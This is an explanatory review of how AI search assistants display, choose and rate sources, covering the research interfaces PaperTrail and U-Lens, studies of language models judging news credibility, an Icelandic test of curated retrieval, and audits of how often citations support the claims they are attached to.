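Two research systems go further than any of these displays. The first, PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), answers questions about scientific papers and shows which of the papers' claims the answer includes and which it leaves out. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads each paper and lists its checkable claims, and other software finds the sentences in the paper that relate to each claim. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims. The system then selects the paper claims relevant to the question and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.

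The user can click any claim in the answer to see its match. A panel lists the relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it omits them, and a bar shows the share included. Citations can't show these omissions because they relate only to what the answer contains. But the panel covers only papers already in the system, and the system can miss claims. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it found 88 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked. On another set, whose reference claims came from a language model, it found 62 percent.

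The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each used it for one writing task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler interface highlighted sentences in the answer, and clicking on one brought up the matching passage from a paper. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a roughly 300-word draft by a language model about four papers on Mars exploration.

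Participants rated their trust in the model at 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the simpler interface. But they didn't edit the drafts more heavily with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the final texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable. More than half mentioned lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a newly typed question.

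The study measured how much people edited but not whether they fixed the errors, so its results don't quite establish that people became more sceptical and did nothing about it. Someone who corrected one false number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the system.

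### U-Lens: finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty instead of its sources. It is designed for long answers, where labelling a sentence "low confidence" doesn't tell the reader what is wrong with it. It can mark single dates or names, whole sentences, longer passages, and statements that seem to conflict with each other.

To score most of these items, the researchers took 7,059 of them from 150 answers and had a language model with web search label each one as supported or not. They used the labels to fit a statistical model that estimates, from the token probabilities and similar signals, how likely an item is to be supported:

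priority = 1 − estimated probability that the item is supported

An item with a 30 percent chance of being supported gets a priority of 0.7. For conflicting statements, the priority is the software's confidence that it has found a real conflict. A panel ranks the items by priority. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong, what evidence would help, and whether to search the web or ask another model.

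In the user study, 18 people aged 18 to 26 each checked one long answer with U-Lens and another with an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They were told to imagine passing the text on to a teammate and could check only five statements. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. They judged 72.5 percent of the statements they checked correctly with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

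Both interfaces used the same scoring model, so people probably chose better checks with U-Lens because of how it divided up, ranked and explained the doubtful items. In terms of the checking rule, it directed them to the statements most likely to contain an error. The test conditions were favourable, however, because a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and the researchers left out any that were nearly free of errors. With a more accurate assistant, more of the marked items would be correct.

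The ranking also gives the system more control over what people read. Six participants worried that it fragmented their reading or drew their attention away from the rest of the text. One said about an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The measures of accuracy and wasted checks cover only the statements people chose to check, so they don't measure how many errors stayed in the text.

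### What the main assistants show in late 2026

Commercial assistants show much less than this. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT answers that use web search may include citations, which users can click to open or, on a desktop computer, hover over to preview. A Sources button, when available, opens a list of the cited sources and "other relevant links", so the answer may not cite every page on the list. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing or rolling out a version that sometimes moved the button into a three-dot menu.

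Google has been making links more prominent in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more links next to the text they relate to, and desktop previews that show the site's name or the page's title. Links to publications the user subscribes to carry a "Subscribed" label. Quotations from forums and social media can include the name of the author or community, which helps readers recognise a personal opinion. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that the company has also introduced Preferred Sources, a feature for sites that users choose themselves.

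These additions are mainly meant to get people to visit websites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) quotes Google's description of another such addition, short statements of "why a link might be helpful to visit". For a reader who wants to check a claim, the sentence on the page that supports it would be more useful.

Google's Gemini app has a Sources button under some answers. If the button is missing, the app provided no links for that answer, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. In 2024 the app also had a double-check feature, which searched for web content similar to each statement and highlighted matches in green. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* warned that Gemini had not necessarily used the linked content to write the answer, which is the usual limitation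 of sources found after an answer is written.

Anthropic promises that every Claude response using web search will include citations, with source links and "relevant quotes when appropriate". Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists the page's title and the cited text among the data that software developers building on Claude receive with a citation, so they can display the passage next to the claim.

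OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, but it gives the same warning for every answer. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Budaraju's announcement describes a confidence level for individual answers or a way of marking sources that disagree.

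## Who should judge the sources

An assistant has to judge sources, because a search returns more pages than one answer can use. The company behind the assistant can leave that judgment to the model or take it from professional raters, a crowd, an institution's approved list or the user. It can also show facts about each source, such as its date and owner, without giving a verdict. These options go wrong in different ways, and they differ in who can object to a bad rating.

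| Who judges | Who can contest a rating | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Almost nobody, because publishers and users rarely see the rating | It follows the publisher's reputation, and other models share its errors |
| Professional raters | Publishers and readers, who can point to the written criteria | One grade covers a whole outlet, and most websites have no grade |
| A crowd | Anyone who can add a rating | Political camps favour their own side, and organised groups can flood the vote |
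| An institution's list | Whoever has influence over the institution | The list has gaps and goes out of date |
| The user | The user, by changing the settings | People may pick sources they already agree with |
| Nobody (facts only) | Anyone who can look up the facts | The assistant still chooses the sources and the facts |

Most of the research on these options concerns news outlets, so it is a weaker guide to the clinics, shops and government departments that assistants also cite.

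### How model ratings compare with human ones

Researchers usually test a model's ratings against those of professional raters. The best known are NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff grade news outlets on criteria such as factual accuracy and editorial standards.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, compared language models' ratings of news sites with those of human experts. For the 2025 version of the paper, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. They prompted each model to score every site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. The expert scores came from a list that merges six sets of ratings. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the sites in the same order and 0 when the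 orders are unrelated.

The correlation between models and experts averaged 0.50, and GPT-4 reached 0.54. The correlation among the models was much higher, averaging 0.79, even though three different companies built them. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first, for the same reason that Goldman's novice learns little from an expert who just repeats another expert.

Some of the errors were simple mix-ups. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Smaller models made more of these errors, while larger ones more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites.

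A single correlation doesn't show which outlets caused the disagreement. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, where OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated 32 percent unreliable and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent.

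Wrongly rejecting good outlets would matter more in a real search than in this test, where nearly half the outlets were bad. Suppose a search system considers 200 pages, 20 of them from unreliable outlets. A model that catches all 20 but also rejects 35 percent of the other 180 will reject 83 pages, including 63 from reliable outlets. The answer will contain little bad information, but it will rest on too narrow a set of sources, and the reader won't know what is missing.

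The models also differed on middling outlets. Loru and colleagues had Media Bias/Fact Check grades, which include a middle category, for 923 of the outlets. The models matched over 90 percent of the high and low grades. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three quarters of the middling outlets unreliable, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. If a company replaced one of these models with another, many ordinary, imperfect outlets could gain or lose standing without anyone deciding that they should.

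The models' errors also varied with outlets' political leaning. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models more often rejected those that leaned right, and they tended to overrate outlets in the centre and on the left. Yang and Menczer likewise found a liberal bias in the default ratings of all the models they tested. Some conservatives think that professional raters are biased against the right. If so, the models are even more biased, since they rejected right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard had approved.

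A smaller test found closer agreement with experts. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three openly available models about 27 American and 20 German outlets. They compared the answers with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and with public surveys broken down by political camp. All three models agreed closely with the experts and less closely with the public. On American outlets, their answers were closest to centre-left opinion, while the German results were more mixed.

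This result may overstate progress because the 47 outlets were ones that surveys had asked the public about, so most were probably familiar names. The models may also have learned the experts' grades in training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named one of the rating sources in 1.8 percent of its explanations. A model that repeats ratings it learned from Media Bias/Fact Check will agree with them closely but add no new information. All the models in these three studies are older than those behind the main assistants in late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to current products.

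### Judging a source by its name

A model can get most of what it needs to rate an outlet from the outlet's web address, without reading any of its content. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini only the address, it scored 0.78 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.86 when it could also read the homepage. OpenAI's model scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage as well.

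In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six dull news articles on subjects such as transport and public health, changing only the newspaper's name at the top to isolate its effect. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, whether this was a credible news source. The odds it gave to "yes" over "no" correspond to a probability of 99.8 percent for *The New York Times* and about 1 percent for the *National Enquirer*.

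The model's ranking of the eight outlets mostly matched Media Bias/Fact Check's, with a correlation of 0.88, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. To test whether the writing also mattered, the researchers made well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same facts. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the sourcing, and the model still judged a badly sourced article credible when it carried a respected name. The model was asked about the news source rather than the article, which makes this result less damning, since one bad article is weak evidence against a newspaper with a long record. But an assistant has to decide whether to use a particular page, and it will let bad articles through if it only judges the publisher, which is easier.

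The same habit affects what models choose when they act for a user. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models on tasks such as choosing a product, a hotel or a paper to cite. They set up choices between two items, one of which met one fewer of the user's requirements. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the model chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, it almost never did.

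Hiding the source or supplying missing information about the items weakened the effect, which suggests that the models partly used the source's name to fill gaps in what they knew. People booking hotels do much the same, which is reasonable until the details are available. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found preferences that are harder to defend. When the researchers replaced the names of social media news sources with their follower counts, some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured sources with fewer.

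A publisher's record is real evidence, so hiding every publisher's name from the model would be a poor remedy. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice has. Asking the model narrower questions looks more promising. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, asked an old model, GPT-3.5, to sort outlets into low, mixed and high factual accuracy from their names alone. It was right 51 percent of the time, less often than someone who always guessed "high". The researchers then asked it 18 specific questions about each outlet, including its stance on particular politicians and topics, and trained simple software to predict the grade from the answers. The software was right 81 percent of the time.

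That method still used human grades to train the software, and the researchers found that the models did better on popular and American outlets. But specific questions also let people dispute the answers. A publisher can show that it names its owner or that it corrected a story, but it has no way to dispute an overall score of 0.4, and it will usually never learn that an assistant passed it over.

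### What professional raters can and can't cover

Professional raters already work from specific questions. To judge political bias, for example, Media Bias/Fact Check looks at an outlet's position in 16 policy areas, such as taxes and immigration, and defines what counts as left and right in each. Someone who thinks a grade is wrong can say publicly which definition the raters misapplied, and other people can judge who is right.

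The raters can't cover the whole web. The merged list that Yang and Menczer used had 11,520 sites. Only 7,523 of these appeared in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites, so the list covered about one in 730 of the ranked sites. Most of the unrated sites aren't news outlets, but assistants cite those too, and a news rating doesn't help the dog owner who wants to know about rabies rules.

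A single grade for an outlet also hides differences within it. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, runs opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section. When reviewers examined the Vísir pages that one assistant had cited, every page they marked as untrustworthy came from that section. A single grade for the site would have meant either treating those pages as reliable or penalising Vísir's journalists for pieces they hadn't written.

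Readers have to accept the raters as well. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, surveyed 1,003 American adults in March 2022 about labels that mark social media posts as false. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the effectiveness of labels from independent fact-checkers at 4.24, from news organisations at 4.12, from algorithms at 4.02 and from other users at 3.88. Republicans rated all four lower than Democrats did. The gaps between the sources are small, and the survey measured only people's opinions of the labels. According to Jia and Lee, some earlier experiments found that labels made people believe false posts less and less willing to share them, while others found little effect.

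### What a verdict does to readers

The survey predates ChatGPT. In a later experiment, people followed an AI verdict quite readily. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines each, from 0 to 10, for how accurate they seemed and how likely they were to share them. One group saw no label. A second saw labels from Ground News, which classifies news by political leaning, and a third saw those labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict on the headline: "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

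Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy the most, followed closely by ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT's verdicts had the larger effect on willingness to share. People who saw them gave the highest ratings to headlines marked "accurate" and the lowest to those marked "inaccurate". Some of that pattern might have appeared without labels, since a headline that looks false to ChatGPT may look false to people too. But the researchers report that the verdicts moved ratings both up and down.

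The Ground News labels worked well when they suited a reader's politics, but people discounted them when they didn't, and the labels were less persuasive to conservatives. ChatGPT's verdicts had a fairly even effect across political groups, although people reacted more strongly to verdicts on headlines from their own side. A model might therefore reach readers who have stopped listening to human raters.

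Whether that would be good depends on how often the verdicts are right, which the experiment didn't measure. It recorded only how accurate the headlines seemed to people, so it can't show whether the labels helped them tell true headlines from false ones. It also didn't cleanly compare a machine with an institution, because ChatGPT judged whether a headline was true while Ground News described political leaning, and readers may respond differently to those two kinds of information whoever supplies them. The experiment does support the claim that an assistant's verdict can change what people believe about the news. If the verdicts have the political errors that Loru and colleagues found, readers could absorb those errors, including readers who would have objected to the same rating from a human organisation.

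### Iceland's test of an approved collection

An institution can avoid rating the whole web by letting the assistant answer only from material the institution has approved. Evrópuvefur, the referendum service from the first section, tried this. The University of Iceland was preparing to relaunch it before a vote on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* compares how Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions when they drew on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and editors had approved, and when they searched the web. The paper's "expert reviewers" were five social science students with a background in European affairs. They checked 449 of the answers and could flag any cited source they thought unfit.

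The reviewers flagged a source in 6 percent of the answers from the approved articles and 35 percent of the web answers, but those figures aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date. Web search answered the question in 91.5 percent of the evaluations and the approved collection in 48.5 percent, which is a more useful comparison. The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and much of the debate had moved on.

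When the approved articles didn't cover a question, the model usually said so instead of making something up. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87 percent of those from the approved articles fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 72 percent of those from the web. A service could search its own articles first and use the web only when they fall short, as long as it tells readers which source each answer came from.

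The researchers also tested a looser control, adding a list of trusted websites to the model's instructions. The list came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with the help of language models. Adding it raised the share of the model's citations that went to listed sites from 12 to 21 percent. Since this effect is modest, a company that wants an assistant to stick to a list will probably have to enforce it in the search software.

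Small technical changes may matter more than the list. The version of the service that the reviewers examined never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. In the test of the list, the same model answered the same questions and cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main differences were that the researchers asked for citations in a fixed format and ran the test at a different time. Even with a good policy on sources, a company may not know what its assistant will cite until it checks.

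The reviewers' judgments are open to question. Two of them independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, too few to show whether they would usually agree. The researchers acknowledge that people who study the EU might favour it, and Útvarp Saga, the outlet flagged most often, has a nationalist-leaning audience. An opponent of EU membership could fairly ask why these five people should decide which sources are trustworthy in a vote on Europe. The same objection applies to any list of approved sources. Whoever maintains the list gains editorial power, which is awkward for a publicly funded body during a referendum.

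### Crowds and individual users

A 2024 national survey provides a check on the reviewers. Icelanders rated how independent their news outlets were of political interests. RÚV was rated highest, and the outlets the reviewers flagged most were among the lowest. A crowd can therefore produce a sensible rating, at least for well-known outlets in a small country.

Crowd rating works less well where people disagree along party lines, because their errors are no longer independent. Suppose 55 percent of raters belong to one party and 45 percent to another, and everyone approves only of their own side's newspapers. The majority party's papers will get 55 percent approval and the other party's 45 percent, however accurate either side's reporting is. Adding more raters makes those figures more precise but no better as a guide to accuracy. A system can correct for this by requiring approval from people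 who usually disagree, although many outlets would then have no rating.

The simplest way to avoid imposing a verdict is to let users choose their sources. Besides features like Google's Preferred Sources, an assistant could offer a setting that restricts an answer to certain websites. Few of the main assistants offer one, according to the Icelandic researchers. For example, a vet could limit a search to veterinary journals, and would know better than a rating company which journals to include.

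Most people don't know a subject that well, and they aren't very good at judging outlets on sight. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italians visit six news sites each, read up to two articles on each site and decide whether it was reliable. Participants were about as likely to approve of a site NewsGuard rated unreliable as one it rated reliable. The test was hard, since they had a time limit and judged each site only from its own pages.

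The participants' priorities help explain the result. Before they began, they chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Nearly everyone put factual accuracy first, which is sensible but hard to assess from two articles. Next, they tended to favour writing quality and whether the language was manipulative. Few chose disclosure of who owned and funded the site, and those who did often ranked it last. An unreliable site can easily hire a good writer, so style is a weak guide. Ownership is often more informative, and an assistant could look it up and display it without giving a verdict.

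### Does refusing to rate create false balance?

Showing facts about a source and leaving the verdict to the reader is appealing. If the assistant states that a page is a 2019 opinion piece by a fishing company's director, the reader can weigh that herself, and the director can object if it is wrong. The Icelandic reviewers' comments suggest that such facts would often be enough. Their most common objection was that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece, and the next most common was that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available. An assistant could state any of these in a few words, except perhaps that an outlet is partisan.

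Critics may object that an assistant that won't rate its sources makes a fringe website look as authoritative as a national statistics office. Treating all sources equally also rewards anyone who publishes in bulk. The Icelandic paper describes a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and within a day saw mainstream assistants repeat it as fact.

The objection is right about assistants that set sources side by side and add nothing, but an assistant can also describe the evidence for a claim without ranking the people who publish it. In the journalist's case, the assistant could have reported that the claim appeared on one personal page, published the day before, and that it had found no other source. Nobody would take that for an endorsement. An assistant that reports "twenty trials found no effect and one small trial found a benefit" shows a reader where the evidence points,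 and she can check the summary against the trials, whereas a bare statement that one source is more trustworthy than another gives her nothing to check.

Developers' own rules for their models treat balance similarly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on contested questions but rejects false balance. Under it, Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even if some people won't like it, and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was reorganised in October 2026 and lists both human agency and honesty and transparency among its five main values. These rules cover how to treat users and disputes, but they don't settle which publishers to believe. For instance, Anthropic's document tells Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites, but Claude has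 to work out which ones are unreliable.

Describing evidence still requires judgment, because someone has to choose which facts to show, and that choice can be slanted. An assistant that mentions funding only when industry pays for a study will make industry look uniquely suspect, even if every fact it gives is true. Showing the same set of facts for every source, such as its type, date, author and funder, would make slanting harder. The order and number of sources also influence readers. An answer can present only one side even when each of its sources is sound, which is why the Icelandic researchers want reviewers to judge an answer's balance separately from its sources.

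The approach is weakest when there is little evidence to describe. In the first hour after an explosion, a reader may have only two conflicting reports and the names of the outlets that published them. The outlets' past accuracy is then the best evidence available. The assistant can describe that record without grading the outlets, for example by saying that one has published corrections to its earlier reports and the other has never corrected a story that a court found false. It can also quote an outside rating if it names the rater and gives the reason for the rating, so that the reader can look it up and the publisher knows whom to contact if it is wrong.

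## Audits of what the signals are worth

A signal can help readers only if it appears more often on good answers than on bad ones. Researchers can test this without readers by checking large numbers of assistants' answers. Their audits show that most citations lead to a page that supports the claim, but a sizeable minority don't, and readers can't tell which is which by looking at the answer.

### Does a citation make an answer more likely to be right?

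Early audits found assistants unreliable about their own sources. In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, and more than 60 percent of the answers were wrong. That October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed assistants' answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

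Companies have since replaced most of the models in those tests, and accuracy on news now looks better. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using BBC reports published the same day in six languages. The chatbots answered 88 percent correctly on average, but the multiple-choice format raised their scores. When the researchers repeated one day's test without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent.

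The researchers told the chatbots to cite their sources, and they did so in 84.7 to 98.3 percent of responses. The chatbots that cited more often weren't clearly more accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third for accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked second for citing and fifth for accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.31, but with only six chatbots it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

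Someone who uses a single chatbot needs to know whether its cited answers are right more often than its uncited ones. GPT-5 was right 85.0 percent of the time and cited a source in 97.8 percent of its responses. Even if every uncited answer was wrong, the cited ones were right only 85.0 ÷ 97.8 = 87 percent of the time, so a citation should raise a reader's confidence in GPT-5's answer by at most two percentage points. When nearly every answer has a citation, the citation's value has to come from the page it links to.

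### Does the cited page support the claim?

In the study described earlier, Seo and colleagues scored 761,495 citations, a collection called CiteTrace. They used 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects including medicine, law, programming and personal finance. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered the questions within the same 15 days, with a prompt that let each model choose which sources to cite and how many. Software then downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them.

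The scores for fidelity, source type and purpose each ran from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a failure. The judge scored fidelity directly. For source type, it only assigned the question to one of ten subject areas and the page to one of six kinds of publication, and a fixed grid gave the score for each combination. Panels of specialists checked the grid's values. A similar grid gave the scores for purpose.

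Overall, 30.6 percent of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1 percent on source type and 5.1 percent on purpose. On fidelity, most cited pages either fully supported the sentence or did not contain the claim at all. Depending on the model, between 2.1 and 15.5 percent of citations pointed to pages that no longer existed or were inaccessible, including a US climate report on a government site that had shut down months earlier.

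Since most answers have several citations, readers will often see a bad one. Depending on the model, 71 to 96 percent of responses contained at least one citation that failed in some respect. In the paper's abstract, the upper figure is given as a share of "users", but the researchers counted responses. The failures also seem to cluster in certain responses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 13.1 percent of its citations failed on fidelity. If those failures were spread at random, about 83 percent of its responses would contain one, but only 62.9 percent did. A warning on the worst answers could therefore be more useful than the average failure rate suggests.

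Google's AI Overviews did better in a separate audit. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model split these into 98,020 claims, checked each against the cited pages, and judged 11.0 percent unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, and conflicted with one another on 1.4 percent. Petrova (2026) reported the result in November as *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, and described it as one claim in nine.

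The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The software didn't download social media pages, and over half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also changed before the software reached the page, so some accurate claims looked wrong.

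The gap between 11 and 31 percent has several causes, since the two teams tested different products with different questions and defined support differently. In the AI Overviews audit, a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and a typical overview cited eight. In CiteTrace, the page linked to the sentence had to support it. An answer that links a sentence to its third source when the evidence is in the fifth would pass the AI Overviews audit but fail CiteTrace. CiteTrace therefore measures what readers find when they click a link to check a sentence.

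Neither figure is the share of claims that are false. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the start-up Oumi analysed AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and found them accurate about 90 percent of the time. The inaccuracies may overlap very little with the unsupported claims, even though this figure is close to the 89 percent of claims that had support.

CiteTrace's percentages also depend on how the researchers built it. GPT-4o mini agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 citations for each score, but it made every judgment, so any consistent error would affect all the results. The software could read only 58 percent of the cited web addresses, and forums blocked it most often. Seo and colleagues infer that the true failure rates are higher, because forums are often unsuitable sources. That inference is reasonable for source type but less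 so for fidelity, since an assistant can report a forum post accurately.

They also chose communities where good answers take expertise and companies have something to sell. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the results are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters them. The grid is also crude because it scores the type of publication, so a specialist's careful blog can fail on a medical question while an official page with an outdated rule passes.

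### Suitable sources or faithful answers

In CiteTrace, no model did well on both fidelity and source type. For GPT-5, 8.0 percent of citations were to an unsuitable type of source and 42 percent were to official institutions, but 42.3 percent failed on fidelity. Anthropic's Claude Haiku had the best fidelity of the ten models, with 12.3 percent of citations failing, but 30.1 percent failed on source type, and nearly a third led to blogs and social media. GPT-5 would be more likely to send the dog owner to a ministry page that doesn't mention the 21 days, while Claude Haiku would be more likely to send her to a blog that does.

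If the two kinds of failure are unrelated within each model, as they roughly were across the whole collection, 53 percent of GPT-5 citations and 61 percent of Claude Haiku citations pass both tests. An auditor who checked only source type would have ranked GPT-5 higher.

Seo and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to the companies' search systems. The company behind a model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in source type and 88 percent in fidelity, while larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company. Because models from the same company scored so similarly, the ten models from five companies amount to little more than five independent cases, which weakens the evidence for a general trade-off. Claude Haiku ranked sixth of the ten on source type.

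One comparison suggests that a company may be able to improve fidelity without getting worse sources. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, failed on fidelity in 18.0 percent of citations, compared with 34.1 percent for its standard model. Their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. However, the reasoning model also cited half as many pages.

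Most of the models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often on high-stakes subjects such as health and money. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader comparing only the answers would have seen no difference in quality. But Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of those citations did not represent the source accurately.

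On contested subjects, a site can look like a news outlet and publish propaganda, so a suitable source type isn't enough. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested assistants on 100 claims about health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs, all of which fact-checkers had debunked. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They used the assistants' ordinary websites and graded the sources mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

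Few citations led to unreliable sites. The share was 0.7 percent for Perplexity, 1.1 percent for Alibaba's Qwen Chat, 2.0 percent for ChatGPT with GPT-5, and 2.3 percent for ChatGPT with the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5 gave an average of 20 sources per chat, and 15 percent of its chats included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity gave six sources per chat, and 3.5 percent of its chats included such a site. Each extra source adds to the chance of including a bad one, even though a longer list may look more thorough to a reader.

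When Qwen Chat cited an unreliable site, about 60 percent of the answer's factual statements rested on such sites. The two OpenAI models gave believers slightly more unreliable sources than they gave checkers, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This test was fairly easy because a fact-check of every claim already existed. Fact-checking sites supplied between 16 and 35 percent of the citations. Most questions people ask have no existing fact-check. The researchers also left unrated sites out of their percentages.

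### A good source for a different fact

An answer can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors on news questions by cause. In 39 percent of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33 percent it found a source on the right topic but with different details. It misread the correct source in only 3 percent.

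One test question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7 percent, but the answer given was 10 to 12 percent, the figure in English-language shipping reports. A reader who opened the cited report would have found that figure there, on a respectable site. The test also has a weakness, because it treats the BBC article as the truth. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions of a sailor, so showing both would have served the reader better than showing either alone.

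Errors like this were most common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any other site when answering Hindi questions. Nothing on the screen warned Hindi speakers that their answers were less accurate, and they had to read English to check that source.

False assumptions in a question caused far more errors. When the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question, as a user with a hazy memory might, accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false fact 64 percent of the time. Readers who start with a mistaken belief most need a warning, but a citation on an answer that accepts the belief would give them another reason to keep it.

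### The same few sites, but different ones for each assistant

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares the sites that ten Chinese and Western assistants cited when asked the same 120 questions in March 2026. The share of citations going to each assistant's 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5 percent for DeepSeek to 70.8 percent for Baidu's Wenxin. Ownership seems to affect which sites are cited, since Baidu's own sites received 24.4 percent of Wenxin's citations, about 14 times their share on the other assistants. Many of the most-cited sites also let ordinary users publish, so the fact that a site is cited often doesn't show that anyone has vetted its pages.

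News citations can be even more concentrated. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed over 366,000 citations from spring 2025, 9 percent of which went to news outlets. Reuters alone received 22.8 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the top 20 outlets received 67.3 percent. For Google and Perplexity, the top 20 received about 30 percent.

Users can't easily get a wider range of sources by asking. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and to AI Overviews in June and July 2026. Ten sites received 43.6 percent of the citations. Adding "List your Sources." to the question barely changed which kinds of site appeared. Commercial health sites were most prominent in answers about medication, where they have the most to sell.

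Concentrating citations on a few sources can be fine if the sources are good. Many of the mental health citations went to PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, and to the Mayo Clinic, both reasonable places to send a user with a question about antidepressants. But when so many citations go to the same sites, an error or gap on one of them reaches a great many people.

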